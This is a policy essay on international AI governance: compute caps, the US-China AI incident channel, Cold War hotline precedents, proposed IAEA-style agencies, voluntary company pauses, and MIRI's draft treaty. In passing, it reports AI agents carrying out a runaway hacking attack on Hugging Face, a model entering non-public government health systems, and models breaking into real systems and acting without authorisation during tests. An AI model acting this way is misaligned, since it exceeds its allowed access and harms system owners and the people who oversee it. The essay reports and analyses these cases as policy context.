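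Training that resembles ordinary use is harder to deal with. Developers now improve models partly by having them produce many answers and rewarding the good ones, so much of the computation is the same as when serving customers. Companies can also get better results from a finished model without further training, by letting it compute for longer on each question. Ansari warns that the line between training and use may stop being a reliable basis for rules. A pause that let companies keep running today's models would depend heavily on that line.

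### Why a fixed cap goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips one month to train today would take about 310 chips one month in five years. Real progress may be faster or slower, but Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 80 times less compute to train than Grok 4, which suggests that efficiency can improve quickly.

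A cap on training compute therefore has two conflicting purposes. It has to rise if it is meant to pick out the largest projects of the day, because developers keep using more compute, but it has to fall if it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a dangerous ability. Ansari cites researchers who would raise the European threshold tenfold to keep up with the largest projects.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute cap. The panel would lower the cap when a new model matched the best earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. They admit that today's tests are imprecise and that the cap would need a large safety margin. Developers would also have an incentive to keep efficient methods secret, which would leave the panel with outdated information.

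Even a perfectly informed panel would add to the inspectors' work each time it lowered the cap. If it cut the cap to a tenth, a tenth as many chips would be enough to exceed it, and inspectors would need about ten times as many spot checks. The stock of chips would also keep growing. Goldstein estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. Before long, inspectors would be looking for groups of chips small enough to belong to a university or a medium-sized company, and the privacy and cost objections that Baker thinks manageable for a few hundred large data centres would become much stronger.

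Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in that model's original training. A developer can also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A compute cap that counts only the original training run will miss much of this work, and lowering the cap enough to include it would also cover a lot of harmless research.

Baker and colleagues accept that no compute limit can hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see inspection as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments learn about a new danger and prepare defences before cheaper models pose the same danger. If preparing defences took longer than expected, the parties could try to slow the spread by limiting chip production or large experiments on more efficient training. Those limits would also need inspectors, and would reach much further into ordinary industry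 and science than a cap on a few very large training runs.

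## What could an international AI body do?

The international AI bodies that exist in late 2026 review research, test some models or give governments a place to talk. No international body can inspect an AI developer or order one to stop.

### What exists now

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the research each year but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Its first sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

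Several governments also run AI safety institutes, such as CAISI in the United States, which test models. Nine countries and the European Commission linked theirs in a network in November 2024, but China is not a member. The institutes have run joint exercises to see whether they get the same results from the same model. Most of them get access to unreleased models only if the developers agree.

On 23 September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, ABC News reported. The Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions, so it could not act against either of them.

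Those two powers also disagree about where governments should make rules for AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). For now, that leaves direct talks between Washington and Beijing as the only AI forum that both governments support.

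### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI, but held no second round. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China could learn the same about American AI, so each side has a reason to say little.

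The first session of the new US-China dialogue on AI took place during the September trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American side proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American team, told CNBC that he wanted common protocols for major risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

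Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement calls it AI.

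The announcements omit almost everything officials would need to use the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

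Two incidents from 2026 show why the definition matters. In one, AI agents carried out a runaway hacking attack on Hugging Face, and Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible. In the other, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Neither incident obviously threatened China's national security, so Washington might not have had to report them under the American proposal. A rule that covered any model acting outside its developer's control would include both, but it would also require each government to tell its main rival about failures at its own leading companies.

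Bessent set out a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes reported that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

The next session was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had announced a date. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, includes Xi's call for more coordination on AI safety but no mention of a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the session only as planned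 for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it.

Bessent did report one result from Shenzhen, an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general, not military decisions, so the two governments may interpret the agreement differently.

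### What Cold War hotlines did

The AI channel is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without restricting what the rival builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up several such measures.

| Measure | What it covered | Who handled it | Arms limits it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hotline, 1963** | Any emergency the leaders chose | Operators on duty day and night | None directly |
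| **Accidents agreement, 1971** | Accidents and unexplained events that risked nuclear war; some missile tests | The hotline, for urgent messages | None directly |
| **Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972** | Dangerous manoeuvres by ships and aircraft | Naval attachés, with a yearly review | None |
| **Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987** | Missile launches, then treaty data | Permanent staff in both capitals | INF, START and New START |
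| **AI incident channel, 2026** | "Incidents", so far undefined | Not announced | None |

The hotline was a response to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading towards Egypt were going to help a damaged American ship. The Soviet Union might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

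The agreement on accidents is a closer model for the AI channel because it specified which events each government had to report, including any unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The Incidents at Sea agreement was also specific. It barred ships from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships or staging mock attacks on them. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints, and these meetings continued through most of the tension of the early 1980s, partly because they were private and professional.

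The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988 and exchanged messages in agreed formats. By early 2023 they had carried more than 25,000 notifications under New START alone. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a link for computer security incidents. The United States used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election, but the link gave it no way to make Russia stop.

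China has often cut contact to show displeasure, while American officials tend to see hotlines as most useful when relations are bad. In February 2023, for example, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would be more reliable if technical staff used it for routine messages, so that answering did not look like a political concession.

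Even a working channel depends on honest reporting. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until two days later, after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might leave no such trace abroad, so the other government might never learn that it should have been alerted.

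The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, a prompt message explaining what had happened and how to block the agents might be the only way China could tell the accident from sabotage.

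### Did the hotlines lead to limits?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the hotline seven weeks before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in the same week as SALT I, and agreed on the risk reduction centres three months before the INF Treaty. This timing suggests that the smaller agreements helped lead to the treaties, but negotiators had been working on all three treaties for years, and better relations probably produced both kinds of agreement.

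The risk reduction centres probably helped arms control the most, because the INF Treaty needed a way to send data about missiles and the centres supplied it. The Incidents at Sea agreement led to no limits on navies. The US Navy opposed such limits but could accept rules of good seamanship because they didn't require it to give anything up. But there is little evidence that the agreement prevented a naval treaty, since none was close.

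The risk that talks will replace limits is greater for AI, because leaders can present the talks as an achievement while avoiding rules at home. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Abiri argues that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

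### A climate panel, an aviation agency or a CERN

Proposals for a stronger body usually borrow from an existing one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has scientists review published studies and does no research of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later. The IPCC's first report helped bring about the UN climate convention of 1992, but global emissions kept rising.

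A scientific panel could give governments a shared view of the danger, which the governments that signed earlier treaties had. The UN's AI panel already works much like its climate panel, the IPCC, but it reports every year, whereas a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Climate scientists publish most of what they know, but the most important evidence about frontier AI often comes from companies' tests of unreleased models. A panel that could demand those results would be far more useful than one that only reviews papers.

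The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for airlines, aircraft and airports. It audits governments, not airlines, to see whether they enforce the standards, and it cannot ground an aircraft. Governments have a reason to comply because other governments can restrict their airlines. The United States, for instance, can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if that country's regulator does not meet ICAO standards. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023, in which an international body would certify countries' rules and members would restrict trade with countries without certification.

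Aviation was easier to standardize than AI because airlines wanted common rules so their aircraft could land abroad, and because everyone could see a crash. An AI developer can serve most of its customers without other countries' permission, and researchers don't yet agree on what makes a model safe. A standards body could start with matters that are easier to settle, such as how to report incidents or protect models from theft.

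A joint laboratory would go furthest, by building frontier AI itself. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory would find both rules difficult to follow, since its models can have military uses and publishing them could be dangerous. CERN's budget of under $2 billion a year is also tiny by the standards of AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need a data centre that costs hundreds of billions of dollars and uses five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

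Belfield's own version is a partnership among the United States, its allies and their companies. It would begin with a pilot project, gradually absorb rival projects and put all frontier training in a few heavily guarded sites. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to one company or one country. But his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until last. Until then, China would face a single project with most of the West's chips, money and talent, and would probably speed up its own AI work.

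### An inspectorate for AI

The most common proposal is an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would have two roles, as the IAEA does. It would promote research and share AI's benefits, and it would also write safeguards and check that countries follow them. It would develop in stages from the existing network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models, then common safeguards, and finally trial inspections of data centres.

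In this design, national regulators would carry out most of the oversight. A developer would have to tell its government before starting a very large training run. Eventually it would also have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. It would have to protect its models from theft, report how its data centres were being used and pass independent tests before releasing a model. The international agency would check that each country's regulator enforced these rules.

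Writing the list of rules is easier than making the choices that would decide whether such an agency worked. The table shows those choices, along with the IAEA's practice and one possible version for AI.

| | IAEA | A possible AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | About 180 countries | The United States and China, then the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for making them |
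| **Access** | Declared sites everywhere; undeclared sites mainly in countries that accept the Additional Protocol | Large data centres and chip factories, with short-notice visits to suspected sites |
| **Staff** | International officials, most of them for up to seven years; a country can refuse an inspector | Engineers on loan from national institutes, who may not join a developer for a fixed period afterwards |
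| **Secrecy** | Inspectors keep a country's data confidential | Inspectors report compliance or a violation; code and model weights never leave the site |
| **Reporting** | Regular reports to a board of 35 countries | Warnings to all members within a day or two |
| **After a violation** | The board can refer a country to the Security Council | Penalties agreed in advance, such as an immediate halt to chip deliveries |

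Taiwan's membership would be a problem for an international AI agency. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, but China claims Taiwan and would object to its joining as a state. Taiwan lost its IAEA membership in the early 1970s, but the IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States. An AI agency could use a similar arrangement, provided China wanted the agency to succeed.

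A country's right to refuse inspectors might cause more trouble under an AI treaty than it has under nuclear safeguards. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced uranium enrichment specialists, and the agency had to send others. Far fewer people understand how frontier models are trained, and many of them have worked for the companies that would be inspected. An agreement could let each country refuse a fixed number of inspectors a year, so that it could exclude a suspected spy but not every competent inspector.

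Penalties are the hardest part. No member of the IAEA's board has a veto, and in June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. But the board's main recourse is the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Automatic penalties would avoid the veto, but governments might hesitate to join because a mistaken finding could cost them billions of dollars before it was corrected. A 30-day halt to new chips, which members could vote to extend, would limit the damage from an error while still putting pressure on a country that cheated.

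### Chips in exchange for regulation

Belfield would enforce his proposed agency's standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. A country could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The parties would first set up a chip registry and check it with random audits. A government that stopped regulating its developers would lose its certificate and could no longer import the chips.

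This is more practical for AI chips than for most goods because so few companies can make them. Belfield notes that between six and 59 manufacturers produce each of the sensitive items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would weaken it slowly. Suppose the country has a fifth of the world's AI computing power. If the world's total quadruples every year, roughly the growth that Goldstein estimates, the country's share falls to 5% after one year and just over 1% after two. It would soon be unable to compete at the frontier. But its existing chips would still work, so it could still train any model that it could have trained before the penalty.

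An agency can also offer rewards. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, Robichaud said that most countries value the IAEA for its help with peaceful projects, from radiotherapy to power plants. The analyst Paul Scharre suggested that members of an AI agreement could get easier access to the most capable models for peaceful work. That incentive would be weaker now than in 2023, when the leading laboratories were moving away from open models, because anyone can now download Chinese models that are only months behind the best.

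The United States already limits China to chips no better than Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own. He also said China was "probably many years behind". If he is right, an offer of better chips could be valuable to China. But the small number of orders suggests that Beijing would rather make its own chips than depend on a supplier that could cut it off. By making the offer, the United States would also give up some of the lead in compute that it has spent years protecting.

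Belfield's plan also has a weaker starting point now. It builds on national rules that governments were introducing in 2024, including an American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Objections and a smaller start

Trager told CyberScoop that no major powers had ever agreed to limit a technology they considered vital to their security and "for which they don't have military substitutes." The nuclear treaties mostly fit his claim. Even the INF Treaty left similar missiles legal on ships and aircraft. If governments come to see frontier AI as irreplaceable, an agency could at best keep it from spreading to other countries.

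That would make an agency run by chip-rich countries look like the Baruch Plan, which would have opened Soviet resources to inspection while the United States still had its bombs. The chip agreement has the same imbalance, because it could be used to punish nearly any country except the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and whose allies make them. One answer is for the United States and China to open their sites to inspection on the same day and under the same rules, before any other country has to. Belfield's plan could include this, but an import ban alone would not achieve it.

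Another objection is that an international body could take too long to set up. The IAEA opened nearly four years after Eisenhower proposed it and did not begin inspecting countries' entire nuclear programmes until the 1970s. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades, although he argues that each step would be useful before the next is taken. Governments can move faster when the first step is small. Trump and Xi approved the incident channel within a week of the September talks, but only by leaving out the details.

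AI companies hold most of the knowledge that inspectors would need, as the Security Council acknowledged when it invited their chief executives to explain the risks. Chemical companies were in a similar position, and they helped negotiators design the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 1997, inspectors have visited thousands of commercial sites under rules that let firms protect trade secrets. But those inspectors mostly look for known chemicals, while AI inspectors would have to rely on the companies they were inspecting to keep learning what was dangerous.

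A body with only two members would avoid some of these difficulties. SALT I led to one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission. American and Soviet officials met there in private at least twice a year to raise suspicions about each other's compliance. It had no inspectors and took no votes. In the 1970s it settled several complaints, including a Soviet one about shelters that hid American missile silos from Soviet satellites during building work. It failed to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

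The joint agency of Argentina and Brazil goes further by carrying out inspections. It borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear institutions. In 1991 the two countries and their agency signed an agreement with the IAEA, which now inspects alongside the joint agency. A two-party body can therefore admit international inspectors later.

An American and Chinese commission on AI could begin by defining reportable incidents and testing the reporting channel every week. Experts from both countries could then run the same tests on an open model, which would expose no secrets. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a similar limited technical exchange as a starting point, though he warns that distrust could hold it back. The two governments would exchange lists of their largest data centres and let a few engineers visit only after these steps. Each step would show whether the other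 side answered messages and told the truth, and either government could stop without having given up any chips or models.

Other countries could reasonably object that the two governments were setting rules for a technology that affects everyone. China, which wants the UN to lead, might publicly make the same objection while taking part. But the UN bodies cannot secure American participation, and any agency that lacked either country would miss most frontier development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne, and an agreed list of reportable incidents would be modest enough to propose there.

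## Would an agreement to pause frontier AI hold, and how would it end?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers wanted a verifiable pause that included every key developer, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading developer stopped.

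Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants AI to advance more slowly, but he still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that laboratories would not have known what to do with the extra time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying those models to learn about such dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

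### From a company's promise to a joint slowdown

In 2023, Anthropic adopted a safety policy that committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Four months later, in the report that cited the INF Treaty, Anthropic called for a way for all the leading laboratories to slow down or pause together. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the company argued that any laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Its proposed pause would therefore start only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries accepted the same conditions and could check on one another. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down.

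A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to stop alone. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company stays in the lead, but only 60% if a rival leads. That company would expect stopping alone to make a bad outcome more likely, but every company can believe that AI will go better under its own lead.

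In late July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The petition did not commit the signers' employers to slowing down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

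The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms of the petition: it might help large companies shape regulation to suit themselves, it was naive about China, and it asked Washington to halt work the companies could halt themselves. The last criticism is only partly fair. One company can stop its own work, but slowing the whole field requires its rivals to slow down too, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree among themselves to hold back their products. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

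### What the companies stopped

Accidents prompted the first pauses. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which a model took unauthorised actions online while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it.

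In September Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears* (Siddiqui, 2026). Days later Amodei published a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then laboratories in democratic countries would agree on limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement that included China. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. Later that month OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in safety tests.

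Anthropic went further on 30 November and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that he wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and that no accident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also reassigned more than 100 technical staff to areas such as alignment. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress by January was too slow, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model* (Johnson, 2026).

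| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Two weeks |
| **31 August** | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| **September** | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| **30 November** | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| **30 November** | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its safeguards improve |
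| **30 November** | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop stronger ones | The first 14 days, as an experiment |

None of these steps was a pause agreement, since each company chose its own terms and could resume at any time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. But Amodei does want American law to let the government block dangerous training and releases.

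### How much time did the delay buy?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. Amodei's claim and this estimate are compatible because a company can lose customers when its model is late, but Anthropic's researchers can keep experimenting and improving their methods while the training run is on hold, and other companies have not stopped.

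The 14-day rule might matter more if Anthropic kept to it. AI systems now do much of the building of their successors, so making researchers wait before they use a new model slows each round of improvement. Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The corresponding estimates for a 14-day wait are about two weeks and four weeks.

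In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently support Lifland's. But both estimates are well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

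Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much a company has given up. Another commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether Anthropic would have been doing other work at that point in its normal cycle anyway. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

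Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would require an international agreement because it is far longer than the American lead over China. In July his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, have drafted a treaty for this purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book on the subject, is the most detailed such text. The researchers describe many of its numbers as guesses.

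The draft sets limits on the compute used in each training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Below 10²² FLOP** | No oversight |
| **10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP** | The developer reports it in advance and hands over its code; inspectors can monitor, refuse or halt it |
| **Above 10²⁴ FLOP** | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |
| **Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP** | Banned, with the same exceptions |

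The upper limit is about three times the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training instead of capping it near today's level. Companies could still run their existing models in data centres that inspectors monitored.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. A group just small enough to stay outside this rule would need years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the chip rule would help enforce that limit fairly well. It would work less well for further training of an existing model, because the same 16 chips could reach the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months. Someone with a copy of a strong open model could exceed that lower limit without owning enough chips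 to attract an inspection.

The treaty would let factories make any number of AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one from production to its declared site. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

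The limits on research go well beyond anything in the nuclear treaties. The agency could ban work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, better AI chips and new approaches to AI. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned work. Inspectors could interview former AI researchers and track where they lived and worked. These rules would keep better methods from undermining the compute limits, but they would severely restrict academic freedom. MIRI's notes cite an American law of 1946 that made many nuclear facts secret from the moment anyone discovered them. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether this kind of secrecy was constitutional, because the government dropped its case against a magazine in 1979.

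### Enforcing the draft treaty

A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce all this. Its 15-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none would have a veto. A majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The agency's director could tighten the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power would help keep compute caps from going out of date.

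If a country broke the rules, the council could call for sanctions, demand that the country give up chips, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. A member could take such action on credible evidence without waiting for the council, even against countries that had never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate.

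A threat to enforce a pause by bombing data centres would be most believable against a small country. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, or China bombed an American one, the country attacked might retaliate even if it had promised not to, and the attack could start a nuclear war. Force could therefore help the two leading powers impose a pause on others, but each would have to comply mainly because it wanted the pause to continue. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors to bombed sites suggests that a strike can also deprive inspectors of the access they need.

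### How earlier treaties ended

Most proposals explain how a pause would begin but include little about how it would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined the termination clauses of earlier arms and environmental treaties and found that none listed conditions for ending the treaty once it had done its job. The clauses mainly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

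| Agreement | Length | Notice to leave | How the clause worked in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty, 1922** | Until the end of 1936, then indefinite | Two years, ending the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in December 1934 |
| **NPT, 1968** | 25 years, then indefinite from 1995 | Three months | North Korea announced in 2003 that it would leave the next day |
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Indefinite | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
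| **START, 1991** | 15 years, with optional five-year extensions | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| **New START, 2010** | 10 years, with up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| **MIRI's draft** | Indefinite | 12 months | – |
| **Finke's proposal** | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months | – |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three months under Article X. He also says Japan left the naval treaty after 24 years, but it gave notice less than 13 years after signing.

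Countries have also found ways around notice periods. In 2003, North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because 89 days had already passed in 1993 before it suspended its first withdrawal. Russia stopped cooperating under New START without formally leaving. A notice period gives useful warning only if the other members can see what the departing country is doing during that time.

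### The battleship pause

The Washington Naval Treaty is probably the closest precedent for a pause among rival powers. After the First World War the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap existing ones that the treaty listed by name. The treaty capped the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3.

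The pause saved each government a great deal of money, and a later treaty extended it to 1936. But navies put more effort into large cruisers, whose numbers the first treaty did not limit, and Finke notes that several members broke the treaty in spirit or outright. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's smaller share from the start. Japan eventually gave notice that it would end the treaty, which expired for everyone at the end of 1936. Japan had begun design studies for the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built, in 1934, while the treaty still applied, and it laid the ship's keel in November 1937.

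The treaty's two-year notice period gave other navies time to respond, since a battleship took several years to build. But a country with enough idle AI chips could pass MIRI's limit within days once the agreement no longer bound it, so the notice period would be almost the only warning other countries had.

### When should the limits end?

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China sign a five-year agreement to cap training compute. In that time, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to raise the cap, and the members would then vote on its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

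Finke borrows the idea of settling details later from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research but did not require them to cut anything. Binding limits came two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse that order, setting the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

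Those conditions would be hard to write. A long period without AI accidents might only show that the cap was working, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. Safety tests could also mislead. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An expert council could weigh such evidence, but governments might refuse to let it decide for them.

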